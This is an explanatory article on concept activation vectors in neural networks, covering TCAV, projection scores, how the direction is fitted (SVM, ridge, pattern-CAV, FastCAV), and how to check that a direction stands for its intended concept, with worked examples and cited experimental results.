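# Concept activation vectors for testing and attributing neural network behaviour (TCAV and projection scores)

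## What a concept direction is and what can be asked of it

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in a neural network's internal activity that represents a concept, such as "striped" in a network that labels photographs or "evil" in one that writes text. Researchers at Google introduced the term in 2017, along with Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a procedure that estimates whether more of the concept would push the network towards a given answer. The projection score is a simpler measurement of how far the network's activity on an input already lies along the direction. Since 2025, researchers have used projection scores to trace a language model's behaviour back to its training data. The two methods are easily confused because they use the same vector.

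A neural network is a calculation done in stages, called layers. The input is a list of numbers (for a photograph, the colour values of each pixel). Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list, and the last layer produces a score for every possible answer. The list a layer computes for a given input is called an activation. The raw score for an answer is called a logit, which the network converts into a probability at the end. An image classifier has one logit per class ("zebra", "fire engine"), and a language model has one per token, the word or piece of a word that might come next. Training adjusts the constants inside the layers over many examples until the answers come out right. No one sets these constants by hand, so the numbers in an activation aren't labelled with what they represent.

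A list of numbers is also a vector. Three numbers give a point in ordinary space, and the same geometry applies to the hundreds or thousands of numbers in a real layer. The dot product of two vectors multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results, so (3, 1, 5) · (2, −1, 0) = 6 − 1 + 0 = 5. If one of the vectors has length one, the dot product is how far the other extends in its direction. It is positive if the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, zero if it is exactly 90, and negative if it is more. The gradient of a logit at some layer is a list of rates, one for each number in the activation. Each rate is how fast the logit changes as that number rises slightly and the others stay fixed.

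### From pixels to concepts

Before TCAV, the common tool for explaining an image classifier was the saliency map, which displays the gradient of a logit with respect to every pixel as a picture, bright where a small change would move the score most. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, criticised these maps for several reasons. Each map covers one picture, so someone who wants to know about zebras in general has to go through zebra pictures one by one and form an impression. The user also can't choose what the map picks up. If the ears are brighter in one cat's map than in another's, the maps still don't provide a number for how important ears are to the answer "cat". More seriously, Kim and colleagues pointed to experiments in which networks with randomised parameters produced maps much like those of the trained network, which is hard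 to reconcile with the idea that the maps show what the network has learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still lists that problem and adds that different attribution methods can explain the same prediction quite differently.

In the Quanta Magazine interview *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think* (2019), Kim observed that people describe a photograph as showing a dog with puffy hair, rather than by the colour values of pixels 100 to 200. Similarly, a doctor checking a cancer classifier wants to know whether "fused glands" counted towards the diagnosis, and no single pixel represents that concept. The TCAV paper describes this as a mismatch between two vector spaces, one whose axes are pixels and neurons and one whose axes are human concepts. An interpretation is a map from the first space to the second, and TCAV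 uses only linear maps.

Concepts enter through examples. The analyst collects pictures that show stripes and a batch of random pictures, runs both through the network, records the activations at one layer, and finds a direction that leads from the random ones to the striped ones. The pictures need not come from the training data, and "striped" need not be one of the network's own classes. In one test Kim and colleagues took 30 pictures per concept from an image search, and that was enough to pick out "arms" as more important than the other concepts they tried for the class "dumbbell". (The drawback is that a concept has to be something examples can show. Kim's own case of a hard one, for images, is "love".)

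The same direction is used for every zebra picture, so TCAV can give an answer about the whole class. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which a small step in the "striped" direction would raise the zebra logit. In the Quanta Magazine interview, Kim describes the score more loosely as how much the probability of the answer goes up, but the formula in the paper counts only whether the logit rises, not by how much.

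### Why a direction

For some concepts, a single neuron, one number in the activation, rises when the concept appears. Looking for a "stripes neuron" would be simpler than looking for a direction, but Barez and colleagues report that individual neurons often respond to several apparently unrelated concepts. The alternative is to represent a concept as a direction, which combines many neurons in fixed proportions. TCAV and projection scoring both assume that moving an activation along one fixed direction adds the concept, and that the distance along it measures how much of the concept is there.

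The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that every concept is a direction, is false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects the counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form, that some concepts are directions, has a great deal of support, but it is nearly impossible to refute because any failure can be blamed on picking the wrong concept.

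Whether a network appears to have a direction for a concept can depend on how the concept is defined. Lee and colleagues describe a small network that had learned the board game Othello from records of play. Linear probes (simple classifiers that read a property off the activations) told black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", relative to the player, accuracy reached 99%. An analyst who tested only for colour would have missed the network's direction for whose piece it was. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim of this kind to name the model, the layer, the concept and the dataset. This seems right, and it applies directly to CAVs, since a good "striped" direction at one layer may not hold at the next layer or for a different collection of photographs. Fitting a CAV also does not reveal when the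 assumption that the concept has a direction is false, because, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, even a random set of images will produce a CAV.

### Present in the activation, or used for the output

Write $h$ for an activation, $v$ for a CAV of length one, and $z$ for the logit of interest. The two measurements are

$$\text{projection score} = h \cdot v, \qquad \text{concept sensitivity} = \nabla z(h) \cdot v.$$

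The projection score and concept sensitivity are both dot products with the CAV. The projection score uses the activation as the other vector, so it measures how much of the concept is present. Concept sensitivity uses the gradient, so it measures how fast the logit would change if the activation moved a small step along the CAV. In the textbook chapter *Detecting Concepts*, Li explains the sign of the sensitivity by the angle between the CAV and the gradient. The gradient points in the direction that increases the logit fastest, so sensitivity is positive when the angle is less than 90 degrees and negative when it is greater.

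Take a layer with three numbers and a logit that depends on them as

$$z = 2a_1 - a_2 + 0a_3,$$

and suppose some input has the activation (3, 1, 5). The gradient is (2, −1, 0). Let each of the three numbers be a concept, with its axis as the CAV.

| Direction | Projection score | Concept sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| first feature, (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 2 |
| second feature, (0, 1, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| third feature, (0, 0, 1) | 5 | 0 |

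The third feature has the largest projection but no effect on the output. Doubling or deleting it would leave the logit at 5, yet an analyst who ordered the concepts by projection would rank it first. Relying on sensitivity can lead to the opposite error. For an input with $a_1 = 0$, the first concept is absent, but its sensitivity is still 2 because adding some of it would raise the logit.

Two changes to the example show how sensitivity can mislead. First, suppose the last term is replaced by $\min(a_3, 4)$, so that the third feature counts only up to a ceiling of 4. The logit is now 9, and deleting the feature would lower it to 5. But the sensitivity is still 0, because $a_3 = 5$ is already above the ceiling and a small increase changes nothing. A derivative measures the effect of a small change, so it can miss a contribution that has already reached its maximum. Second, suppose the formula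 is the original one but the CAV for the third concept is tilted, at (0.6, 0, 0.8), because the first feature tended to accompany the third in the analyst's examples. The sensitivity is then 1.2, and the analyst credits the third concept with an effect that comes entirely from the first.

The projection score's zero point is arbitrary, so a score of 5 isn't unusual if ordinary inputs also average 5. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting the mean activation of neutral inputs before projecting. It measures sensitivity separately, by adding different amounts of the concept vector and taking the slope of the output.

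Information can be present in a system without being used, even outside toy examples. Neuroscientists encountered this problem first. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people sorted the objects. For networks, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models whose task required a grammatical property, such as the tense of a sentence, with models whose task did not. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), when the model gave a wrong answer, a probe on its final layer still found the correct one 73.9% of the time, against a chance level of about 2%.

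In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing a direction. They gave a small language model 50 questions about things that do not exist ("What is the capital of Norlandia?") and 50 about things that do. From the fifth layer on, a linear probe separated the two groups without error, yet the model made up answers to roughly 70% of the questions about nonexistent things. Deleting the part of the activation along a direction used to detect such questions barely changed the probability of the predicted next token, "Nor".

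This is close to the third feature of the example, but the experiment shows only that this direction had little to do with that prediction, not that the model never uses the information. Galeone and colleagues also found another direction that detects fakes about equally well and is almost at right angles to the original, so deleting one leaves the information available along others. Pushing the model hard along a detection direction did cut the made-up answers, to about 40%.

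In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) studied 50 concepts in four language models of seven to nine billion parameters. The models' outputs responded appreciably to movement along only a few dozen directions at a time, around 1% of those available. When probes were confined to these responsive directions, their accuracy at detecting concepts fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but the median success at steering the model's text with the resulting vectors improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model. So ordinary probes rely partly on directions that the rest of the network barely responds to. The responsive directions also changed from one context to the next, and pushing along a fixed concept direction could even make the concept less likely to appear in the output. Sensitivity therefore depends on both the CAV and the input, which is a good reason for TCAV to compute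 it separately for each picture.

Barez and colleagues class CAVs with methods that generally give no causal evidence about what a concept does in the network. This is correct for projection scores but a little too strong for concept sensitivity, which is a derivative and so describes how the logit responds to a small change in the activation along the concept direction. The derivative doesn't show whether that change resembles what real stripes do to the activation.

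### Three meanings of attribution

"Attribution" means giving credit for a model's output, and its exact meaning depends on what receives the credit. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han et al., 2025) distinguishes attribution to input features, to training data and to model components such as neurons or layers, and argues that the methods for all three share the same few techniques. Work with CAVs also attributes outputs to input features and training data, but it replaces components with concepts.

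TCAV credits an output to concepts using concept sensitivity, which is the output's sensitivity to a change along the CAV. A saliency map credits the output to parts of the input, using sensitivity to each pixel or word instead. An analyst can also compute a saliency map for a concept by replacing the logit with the projection score. For the concept "stripes", the map then marks the parts of the picture that contribute to the stripes score, whether or not the stripes affected the answer "zebra".

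Attributing a behaviour to training data means finding which examples caused the network to behave that way. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) was an early attempt to use CAVs for this. Recent methods mostly rank training examples by projection score, which measures how far an example's activations lie along the concept direction. They use the score alone or as a difference between two answers, and some also use gradients. Projection scores take little compute because they need no gradients or retraining. But a high score shows only that the example contains the concept. The direct way to test whether training on the example changed the model's behaviour is to train again without it.

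## Choosing examples, a layer and a way to fit the direction

Both measurements depend on the CAV, which depends on the analyst's choice of concept examples, contrasting examples, layer and method for fitting the direction. Changing the fitting method can reverse the sign of the result.

### Concept examples and what to contrast them with

Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept for "dumbbell", which is near the low end. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) varied the number of examples for three image classifiers in *FastCAV*. They recommend at least 60 per concept, because above that number the CAVs reliably distinguished concept pictures from random ones. Easy concepts need fewer. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a Cambridge dissertation on making TCAV more stable, Martin (2019) deleted 30 of 34 striped pictures at random, and the TCAV scores for "zebra" still fell in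 a fairly narrow range. Pictures of stripes are much alike, however, and the same test with "grassland", a more varied concept, gave more scattered scores.

The content of the example pictures can matter more than their number. Martin trained a linear classifier on striped textures, most of which filled the whole frame, and it put only 44 of 150 zebra photographs on the striped side. After Martin added one photograph with stripes only in the middle, the count rose to 136 and the TCAV score rose from 0.54 to 0.61. The examples should therefore vary in the same ways as the inputs the analyst wants to explain. It is also a little worrying that one picture can change the results this much.

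The usual contrast is a set of random pictures, some of which will contain the concept by accident. Martin suspects this is why classifiers for colours rarely got above 90% accuracy, since a random photograph often has some green in it. Examples known to lack the concept may not work better. For a network that reads chest X-rays, Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the random images with ones whose radiology reports were negative for the finding, and accuracy fell for every fitting method they tried. They suspect a sampling problem. Radiologists may mostly rule out a finding in writing when they had some reason to look for it, which would make these images resemble the positive ones.

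Random pictures are easy to collect, and Martin recommends using 500 rather than 50 because a different random batch gives a different CAV. A classifier trained on many more random pictures than concept pictures needs weights to compensate. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) add in *α-TCAV* that accuracy becomes misleading when the imbalance is extreme, since a classifier that always predicts "not the concept" is then almost always right.

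A relative CAV is trained against examples of another concept instead of random pictures. CAVs for brown hair and black hair, each fitted against random pictures, point in similar directions because both include the features that hair of either colour shares. To isolate the colour, Kim and colleagues train the classifier to separate brown hair from black hair. With three or more related concepts, they train each against a pool of the others, such as stripes against dots and meshes. The projection score along a relative CAV measures whether an input is closer to one concept or the other.

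Relative CAVs are easy to misread. Suppose the analyst fits directions by subtracting mean activations, and write $\bar h_C$, $\bar h_D$ and $\bar h_R$ for the means of concept C, concept D and the random pictures. Then

$$\bar h_C - \bar h_D = (\bar h_C - \bar h_R) - (\bar h_D - \bar h_R),$$

so, before scaling to length one, the sensitivity along the relative direction is the sensitivity to C minus the sensitivity to D. If stripes have a sensitivity of −2 and dots one of −5, the relative sensitivity is +3, although both concepts count against the answer. Swapping C and D also just flips the vector. In Captum's *Concept-based Interpretability*, the documentation of a software library that implements TCAV, the sample output for a pair of concepts is 0.58 and 0.42. The second number is one minus the first and contains no further information.

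### The layer and its activations

Colours are easy to separate at almost any depth of an image classifier, whereas objects and people become easier to separate in later layers. Fitting a CAV at several layers is therefore sensible.

In a convolutional network, the common design for images, a layer's activation is a grid of positions with many numbers at each. Kim and colleagues flatten this grid into one vector. The last convolutional layer of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, gives 100,352 numbers per picture, and some newer networks give over a million. With 60 concept pictures and 60 random ones, each vector has hundreds of times as many numbers as there are examples. Many different directions then usually separate the two sets perfectly, and the examples alone don't determine which one a classifier will return.

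### The formulas

Write $h_i$ for the activation of example $i$, and $t_i$ for its label, +1 with the concept and −1 without. A linear classifier computes $w \cdot h + b$ and answers "concept" if the result is positive. Three common ways to choose the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ are to minimise one of

$$\text{SVM:}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max\bigl(0,\ 1 - t_i(w\cdot h_i + b)\bigr) + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2$$

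$$\text{logistic:}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log\bigl(1 + e^{-t_i(w\cdot h_i + b)}\bigr) + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2$$

$$\text{ridge:}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bigl(t_i - w\cdot h_i - b\bigr)^2 + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2$$

The first part of each penalises wrong or low-confidence predictions, and the second keeps the weights small, with a stronger effect for larger $\lambda$. In the support vector machine (SVM), examples well on the correct side of the boundary don't affect the weights, so the ones near the boundary determine them. The filter-CAV is $w / \lVert w\rVert$, which is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the concept side.

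Kim and colleagues' code fits an SVM by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps using the examples in random order. Captum's example classifier does the same. Martin found that this procedure can return surprisingly different CAVs when only the random seed changes, because it stops before the weights converge. Fixing the seed makes the result repeatable but no more accurate. An exact SVM solver avoids the problem, and Martin found it fast enough.

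The pattern-CAV reverses the regression. It doesn't predict the label from the activation, but the activation from the label. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, took the idea from brain imaging, where researchers had already noticed that a classifier's weights are a poor picture of the signal it detects. The direction $p$ that minimises $\sum_i \lVert h_i - t_i\,p - b\rVert^2$, where $b$ is now a vector, is

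$$p = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(h, t)}{\mathrm{var}(t)}.$$

For labels of 1 and 0, with $n_+$ concept examples and $n_-$ others out of $n$, the covariance is $\frac{n_+ n_-}{n^2}(\bar h_+ - \bar h_-)$ and the variance is $\frac{n_+ n_-}{n^2}$. The fractions cancel and leave

$$p = \bar h_+ - \bar h_-,$$

the mean activation with the concept minus the mean without it. Martin had proposed this estimator for TCAV in 2019. Labels of +1 and −1 halve the length of $p$ and leave its direction alone.

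FastCAV, the method of Schmalwasser and colleagues, subtracts the mean of all the examples together from the mean of the concept examples. Since the overall mean is a weighted average of the two group means,

$$\bar h_+ - \bar h_{\text{all}} = \frac{n_-}{n}\,(\bar h_+ - \bar h_-).$$

The FastCAV vector is the pattern-CAV multiplied by a positive number, so the two are identical after scaling to length one, whatever the sizes of the sets. Evidence on FastCAV is therefore also evidence on the pattern-CAV.

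Scaling the vector to length one doesn't change the sign of any sensitivity, so it doesn't affect TCAV scores, but without scaling, the sizes of sensitivities and projection scores aren't comparable between concepts. The vector's orientation matters more, because reversing it turns a TCAV score of 0.9 into 0.1. This can happen when software labels the concept 0 and the random set 1, since the weights it returns may then point towards the random set. A quick check is whether the concept examples have a higher average projection score than the others.

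### Why a classifier's weights tilt away from the concept

Take a layer with two numbers. Stripes raise the first by 1 on average and don't affect the second, so the mean difference is (1, 0). Brightness has nothing to do with stripes in these pictures, but it moves both numbers together. Within each set, the covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Pahde and colleagues call a signal like brightness a distractor. Compare a dark striped picture with activation (0, −1) and a bright plain one with activation (1, 1). The plain picture looks more striped if judged by the first number alone. Subtracting 0.9 times the second number from the first gives the striped picture 0.9 and the plain one 0.1, which is the right order. The second number helps a detector because it measures the brightness that contaminates the first.

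A classifier finds this correction by itself. Along any direction $(1, w_2)$, the means of the two sets are 1 apart, because stripes don't affect the second number. The variance within each set is $1 + 1.8\,w_2 + w_2^2$, which falls from 1 at $w_2 = 0$ to its minimum of 0.19 at $w_2 = -0.9$. The best separating direction is therefore proportional to $(1, -0.9)$. If the activations follow a normal distribution and the sets are equally large, this direction classifies 87% of pictures correctly, compared with 69% for the first number alone.

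The vector (1, −0.9) is 42 degrees away from the direction in which stripes change the activation, so moving along it adds stripes and also darkens the picture. Suppose the gradient of the logit is (0.8, 1), so the logit rises with both components of the activation.

| | Direction, length one | Accuracy as a detector | Concept sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern-CAV | (1, 0) | 69% | +0.80 |
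| Filter-CAV | (0.74, −0.67) | 87% | −0.07 |

The filter-CAV is the better detector, but it gives the wrong sign. Adding stripes to a picture would raise the logit, while an analyst who used the filter-CAV would conclude that stripes slightly lower it.

For two normally distributed sets with the same covariance, the best separating direction is $\Sigma^{-1}(\bar h_+ - \bar h_-)$. It matches the pattern-CAV if the activations vary equally in all directions, but usually not otherwise. The fitted direction also depends on the regularization strength $\lambda$. Ridge regression with a very small $\lambda$ gives (1, −0.9). With $\lambda = 1$ it gives (1, −0.45), which is 24 degrees from (1, 0) and has a sensitivity of +0.32. The sensitivity turns positive once $\lambda$ passes 0.125. So $\lambda$, which analysts often leave at its default, can determine whether a concept appears to count for or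 against a class.

The scale of the activations causes similar trouble. Multiplying one component of the activation by ten in every example also multiplies the concept's effect on it by ten, but Pahde and colleagues show that the corresponding weight in an unpenalised logistic regression shrinks to a tenth. The corresponding component of the pattern-CAV grows tenfold, as the effect does. They also prove that noise unrelated to the labels leaves the pattern-CAV unchanged on average. But a distractor that differs on average between the two sets does change it. For example, if the striped pictures are also brighter than the random ones, the mean difference includes brightness.

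### Tests with known concept directions

Pahde and colleagues tested the argument on image classifiers where they could add or remove the concept themselves. They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma pictures in ISIC2019, which contains 25,331 photographs of skin lesions. In Bone Age, which contains 12,611 X-rays of children's hands, they brightened 20% of the images in one age group. With FunnyBirds, a generator of cartoon birds, they made ten classes, each defined by one part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, while all other parts varied at random. The true concept direction for a picture was its activation with the concept minus its activation without it.

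In VGG16, an older image classifier, the pattern-CAV was closer to the true direction than the SVM's weights at all 13 convolutional layers and on all three datasets. The SVM was better at separating pictures with the concept from those without it. Rescaling the activations first brought the filter-CAVs closer to the true direction, but not as close as the pattern-CAV. The pattern-CAV's advantage follows partly from defining the true direction as the average difference between activations with and without the concept, which is what a difference of means estimates. This is still the right definition for TCAV, because a sensitivity is meant to measure the effect of adding the concept.

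The FunnyBirds networks were also used to test the TCAV score itself. A network can recognise a class there only by its defining part, so the score for that part should be far from 0.5, the value that indicates no influence. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the average distance from 0.5 over the ten classes was 0.5, the largest possible, for the pattern-CAVs and smaller for the filter-CAVs. Maps of the sensitivity at each position suggest that noise caused the difference. For some birds defined by a wing, the filter-CAV gave a positive sensitivity at the wing, but negative noise from the rest of the picture outweighed it. In ResNet18, every method reached the full distance of 0.5. A weakness of this measure is that it doesn't penalise a reversed sign, since scores of 0 and 1 are equally far from 0.5.

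A third experiment depends less on how one defines the true direction. Pahde and colleagues trained the networks further with a penalty on the square of the concept sensitivity, to make them stop using the timestamp or the brightness as a shortcut. If the CAV points the wrong way, the penalty suppresses the wrong thing. They then measured accuracy on test pictures that all contained the artefact:

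| Network and dataset | No correction | SVM filter-CAV | Pattern-CAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ISIC2019 | 28% | 36% | 69% |
| VGG16, Bone Age | 50% | 70% | 75% |
| ResNet18, ISIC2019 | 54% | 59% | 73% |
| ResNet18, Bone Age | 48% | 73% | 67% |
| EfficientNet-B0, ISIC2019 | 55% | 54% | 61% |
| EfficientNet-B0, Bone Age | 46% | 50% | 61% |

The pattern-CAV did better than the SVM in five of six cases. The exception was ResNet18 on Bone Age, possibly because other useful signals correlate with brightness. For VGG16 on ISIC2019, a separate attribution method assigned 62% of the credit for the predictions to the timestamp. That share fell to 55% after correction with the SVM's direction and to 26% with the pattern-CAV.

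On clean ISIC2019 pictures, the correction lowered ResNet18's accuracy from 84% to 76% with the pattern-CAV and to 82% with the SVM. The gains were much smaller for artefacts that were already in the skin photographs. For rulers, VGG16 rose from 72% to 79% with the pattern-CAV and to 74% with the SVM. For band-aids, the two methods reached 79% and 78%, and for skin markers neither helped. The large differences come from artefacts the researchers planted, so an analyst working with natural concepts can expect smaller ones.

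### Which estimator to use

For TCAV, and for anything else that moves activations along the CAV, the pattern-CAV is the better default. It has no $\lambda$ to tune and no random seed, and it's much faster to fit. Across the networks that Schmalwasser and colleagues timed, FastCAV was on average 46.4 times as fast as the SVM, and at most 63.6 times. Speed matters because Kim and colleagues refit the CAV against many random batches, typically 500. For EVA-02, a large image classifier, one SVM fit took about 302 seconds and one FastCAV fit 6.1, so 500 fits would take about 42 hours with the SVM and 51 minutes with FastCAV.

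The case for classifiers is stronger when the aim is detection. Pahde and colleagues give the example of a concept bottleneck, a model that first converts an activation into a score for each concept and then predicts from those scores alone. Each score has to distinguish pictures with the concept from those without it, and cancelling distractors helps with this. The same reasoning applies to a projection score used only to find inputs containing the concept.

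But the advantage may not appear with few examples. Schmalwasser and colleagues used 60 concept pictures and 60 random ones, and on new pictures FastCAV was more accurate than the SVM in 43.6% of cases, less accurate in 36.9% and equally accurate in the rest. A classifier needs enough examples to estimate how a distractor behaves before it can cancel it, which is probably why this result is less favourable to classifiers than Pahde and colleagues'. Estimating the whole covariance matrix from so few pictures worked poorly. In one network, the formula with $\Sigma^{-1}$ reached 63% accuracy, while FastCAV reached 97%.

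Two methods can be similarly accurate and still produce different directions. Schmalwasser and colleagues describe their CAVs as highly similar to the SVM's, with an average cosine similarity (the dot product of two vectors of length one) of 0.8 to 0.9 in most networks. Those values correspond to angles of roughly 37 and 26 degrees. In the last layer before the output of EVA-02, the similarity was 0.75, almost the same as in the two-number example above, where the sign reversed. How much the difference in direction matters depends on the gradient. In the TCAV results they compared, for classes such as "ladybug" and "zebra", both methods ranked the concepts similarly.

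The difference of means can also fail. At one late layer of ViT-B/16, another image classifier, the SVM separated a concept with 95% accuracy, while FastCAV managed 55%, barely better than guessing. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute such cases to the two means being close together compared with the spread of the examples. The two methods' accuracies differed by more than 25 percentage points for 2.8% of their CAVs, and FastCAV was more accurate in most of these cases. Since FastCAV takes little compute, an analyst who fits a classifier can also compute the FastCAV direction and compare their accuracy on held-out examples. If only the classifier does well, the concept is present in the layer, but the mean difference may be mostly sampling noise, and the analyst should collect more examples before trusting a sensitivity measured along it.

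## Checking that the direction stands for the intended concept

Any two sets of pictures yield a direction, so an analyst who labels a CAV "car" needs evidence that it represents cars. Concept alignment is the degree to which a CAV captures the intended concept rather than features correlated with it. Analysts usually use held-out accuracy as evidence of alignment. They set aside some labelled examples, fit the classifier on the rest, and check how many of the held-out examples it classifies correctly. Kim and colleagues held out a quarter of their examples and used the accuracy at each layer as a rough guide to where the network learns a concept.

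Accuracy on the training examples is useless for checking a direction. In *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025), the classifiers for all 148 concepts separated their training pictures perfectly. Accuracy on held-out pictures falls towards 50% when the layer doesn't represent the concept linearly, but it can stay high when the direction stands for roads instead of cars. The held-out pictures come from the same collection as the training pictures, so if cars mostly appear on roads in one set, they do in the other, and a road detector scores well on both.

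### Probes trained without the concept

To find out how well such a detector can score, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues built some on purpose. They used ResNet50 and 148 kinds of object from Broden, a collection of photographs with the objects outlined. For "car", the procedure is:

1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 pictures with a car and 50 without.
2. Run it on further pictures without cars, and collect 50 that it wrongly labels as cars.
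3. Train a second probe to tell these 50 mistakes from the 50 ordinary carless pictures of step 1.
4. Test both probes on 100 new pictures with cars and 100 without.

The second probe was trained on pictures without cars, and its direction is a false-positive CAV. Across the 148 concepts, such probes still averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two CAVs for a concept had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.54 between the CAVs for countertop and toilet, the most similar pair for different concepts.

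The accuracy is stronger evidence than the similarity, because the design itself raises the similarity. Both probes use the same 50 negative pictures. If an analyst draws three equally large random batches containing no concept, and computes two pattern-CAVs by subtracting the third batch's mean from the mean of each of the others, the sampling noise in the third mean enters both vectors. Their cosine similarity is then about 0.5. Classifiers may give a different figure, but shared negatives raise their similarity too. The first probe also selects the false positives, so these lean towards its direction, including any errors in that direction.

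Nor is all of the overlap misalignment. For "dog", the false positives seem to share the features of living animals, and a good dog CAV should include some of those. For "car" they were scenes with roads and buildings, which is a clearer failure. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tried removing the shared part:

$$v_{\text{cured}} = v - (v \cdot v_{\text{fp}})\,v_{\text{fp}},$$

where $v$ is the ordinary CAV and $v_{\text{fp}}$ the false-positive one, both of length one. Road and vegetation then faded from synthetic images made to match the car CAV. At a similarity of 0.62, the subtraction removes 38% of the vector's squared length, and for dogs some of that would be fur and legs. Adding the false positives to the negative examples and refitting may work better, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues leave that open.

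Probes on language models can also respond to features other than the intended concept. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that merely sounded harmful. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports a 37.9% drop in performance when probes for language proficiency were tested on texts from outside their training corpora, apparently because they had picked up on language and topic. Better data may not remove the problem entirely. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes a probe that still gave some weight to other features in a set-up designed to make learning the concept alone as easy as possible.

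### Measures of alignment

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three kinds of measure to supplement accuracy. Hard accuracy is a probe's accuracy on test pictures whose backgrounds the analyst has replaced with random images that lack the concept. For example, a car probe that depends on the road in the background should fail when the car appears somewhere else.

The segmentation score measures how much of the evidence for the concept comes from the object itself. Let a convolutional layer have $P$ positions, with an activation $h_{c,p}$ for channel $c$ at position $p$. The contribution of each position to the probe's output is

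$$\phi_p = \frac{b}{P} + \sum_c v_{c,p}\,h_{c,p},$$

where $b$ is the probe's offset. With $m_p = 1$ inside the object's outline and 0 outside, the score for one picture is

$$S = \frac{\sum_p m_p \max(\phi_p, 0)}{\sum_p \max(\phi_p, 0)}.$$

If four positions contribute 3, 1, −2 and 0, and the car occupies only the first, the score is 3/4. A map spread evenly over the picture scores the share of the area that the object occupies, so that share is the baseline.

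Augmentation robustness concerns changes that leave the concept in place, such as flipping the picture, removing its colour, adding noise or replacing the background. If the change moves the activation by $\Delta h$, the robustness is

$$R = 1 - \frac{|v \cdot \Delta h|}{\lVert \Delta h \rVert},$$

averaged over pictures. It equals 1 if the activation moves at right angles to the CAV.

The results below are for 50 training pictures with the concept and 50 without. A segmentation-CAV comes from training the map $\phi$ to match the object's outline. A "pooled" CAV has the same weight for a channel at every position.

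| Method | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to a new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Pattern-CAV | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Segmentation-CAV | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Classifier, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Pattern-CAV, pooled | 82.3% | 53.9% | 0.155 | 0.913 |
| Segmentation-CAV, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 | 0.993 |

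Every method's accuracy falls close to chance when the background changes. Some of this drop may occur because cut-out objects pasted onto new backgrounds look unlike the network's training pictures. If this shifts all the scores past a fixed threshold, accuracy falls even when pictures with the concept still score higher than those without it. But the segmentation-CAVs lost much less accuracy on the same pictures, so background features probably explain a good part of the drop.

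The robustness figures are harder to use because a meaningless CAV would score higher than every method in the table. This layer has about 100,000 dimensions, so a random direction would be almost at right angles to any given change and would score about 0.997. Robustness is useful for comparing CAVs that have already passed other tests.

The pattern-CAV has the lowest hard accuracy and segmentation score, which seems to count against using it by default for TCAV. It is still the better estimate of how activations differ between the two sets, but the analyst has to make sure that the sets differ only in the concept, because the pattern-CAV resists distractors but not features that accompany the concept. If 99 of 100 car pictures show a road, the one exception hardly changes the mean, whereas a classifier can adjust its boundary to it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that classifiers improved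 with more examples and pattern-CAVs barely did. With plentiful, varied examples, a pooled classifier is a reasonable second check.

### Layers, related concepts and position

A CAV can also mislead because of the layer it comes from, other concepts that often occur with the intended one, or the concept's position in the image. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) tested for all three problems in *Explaining Explainability*. They used ordinary photographs and Elements, which generates images of coloured, textured shapes and defines classes as combinations of properties, such as "striped triangles".

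Take a CAV $v_1$ at one layer and $v_2$ at a later one, and let $f$ be the part of the network between them. The two are consistent if

$$f(h + v_1) = f(h) + v_2$$

for every activation $h$. Nicolson and colleagues prove that, for a smooth $f$, this requires $f$ to be a linear function plus one that repeats with period $v_1$, which is very unlikely in a real network. The common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero shows why. Adding 1 to an activation of 3 raises the result by 1, but adding 1 to −3 changes nothing, so no single $v_2$ fits both. In ResNet50, the mismatch between "striped" CAVs at different layers was smaller than for random directions, but even a $v_2$ optimised to minimise it left some error.

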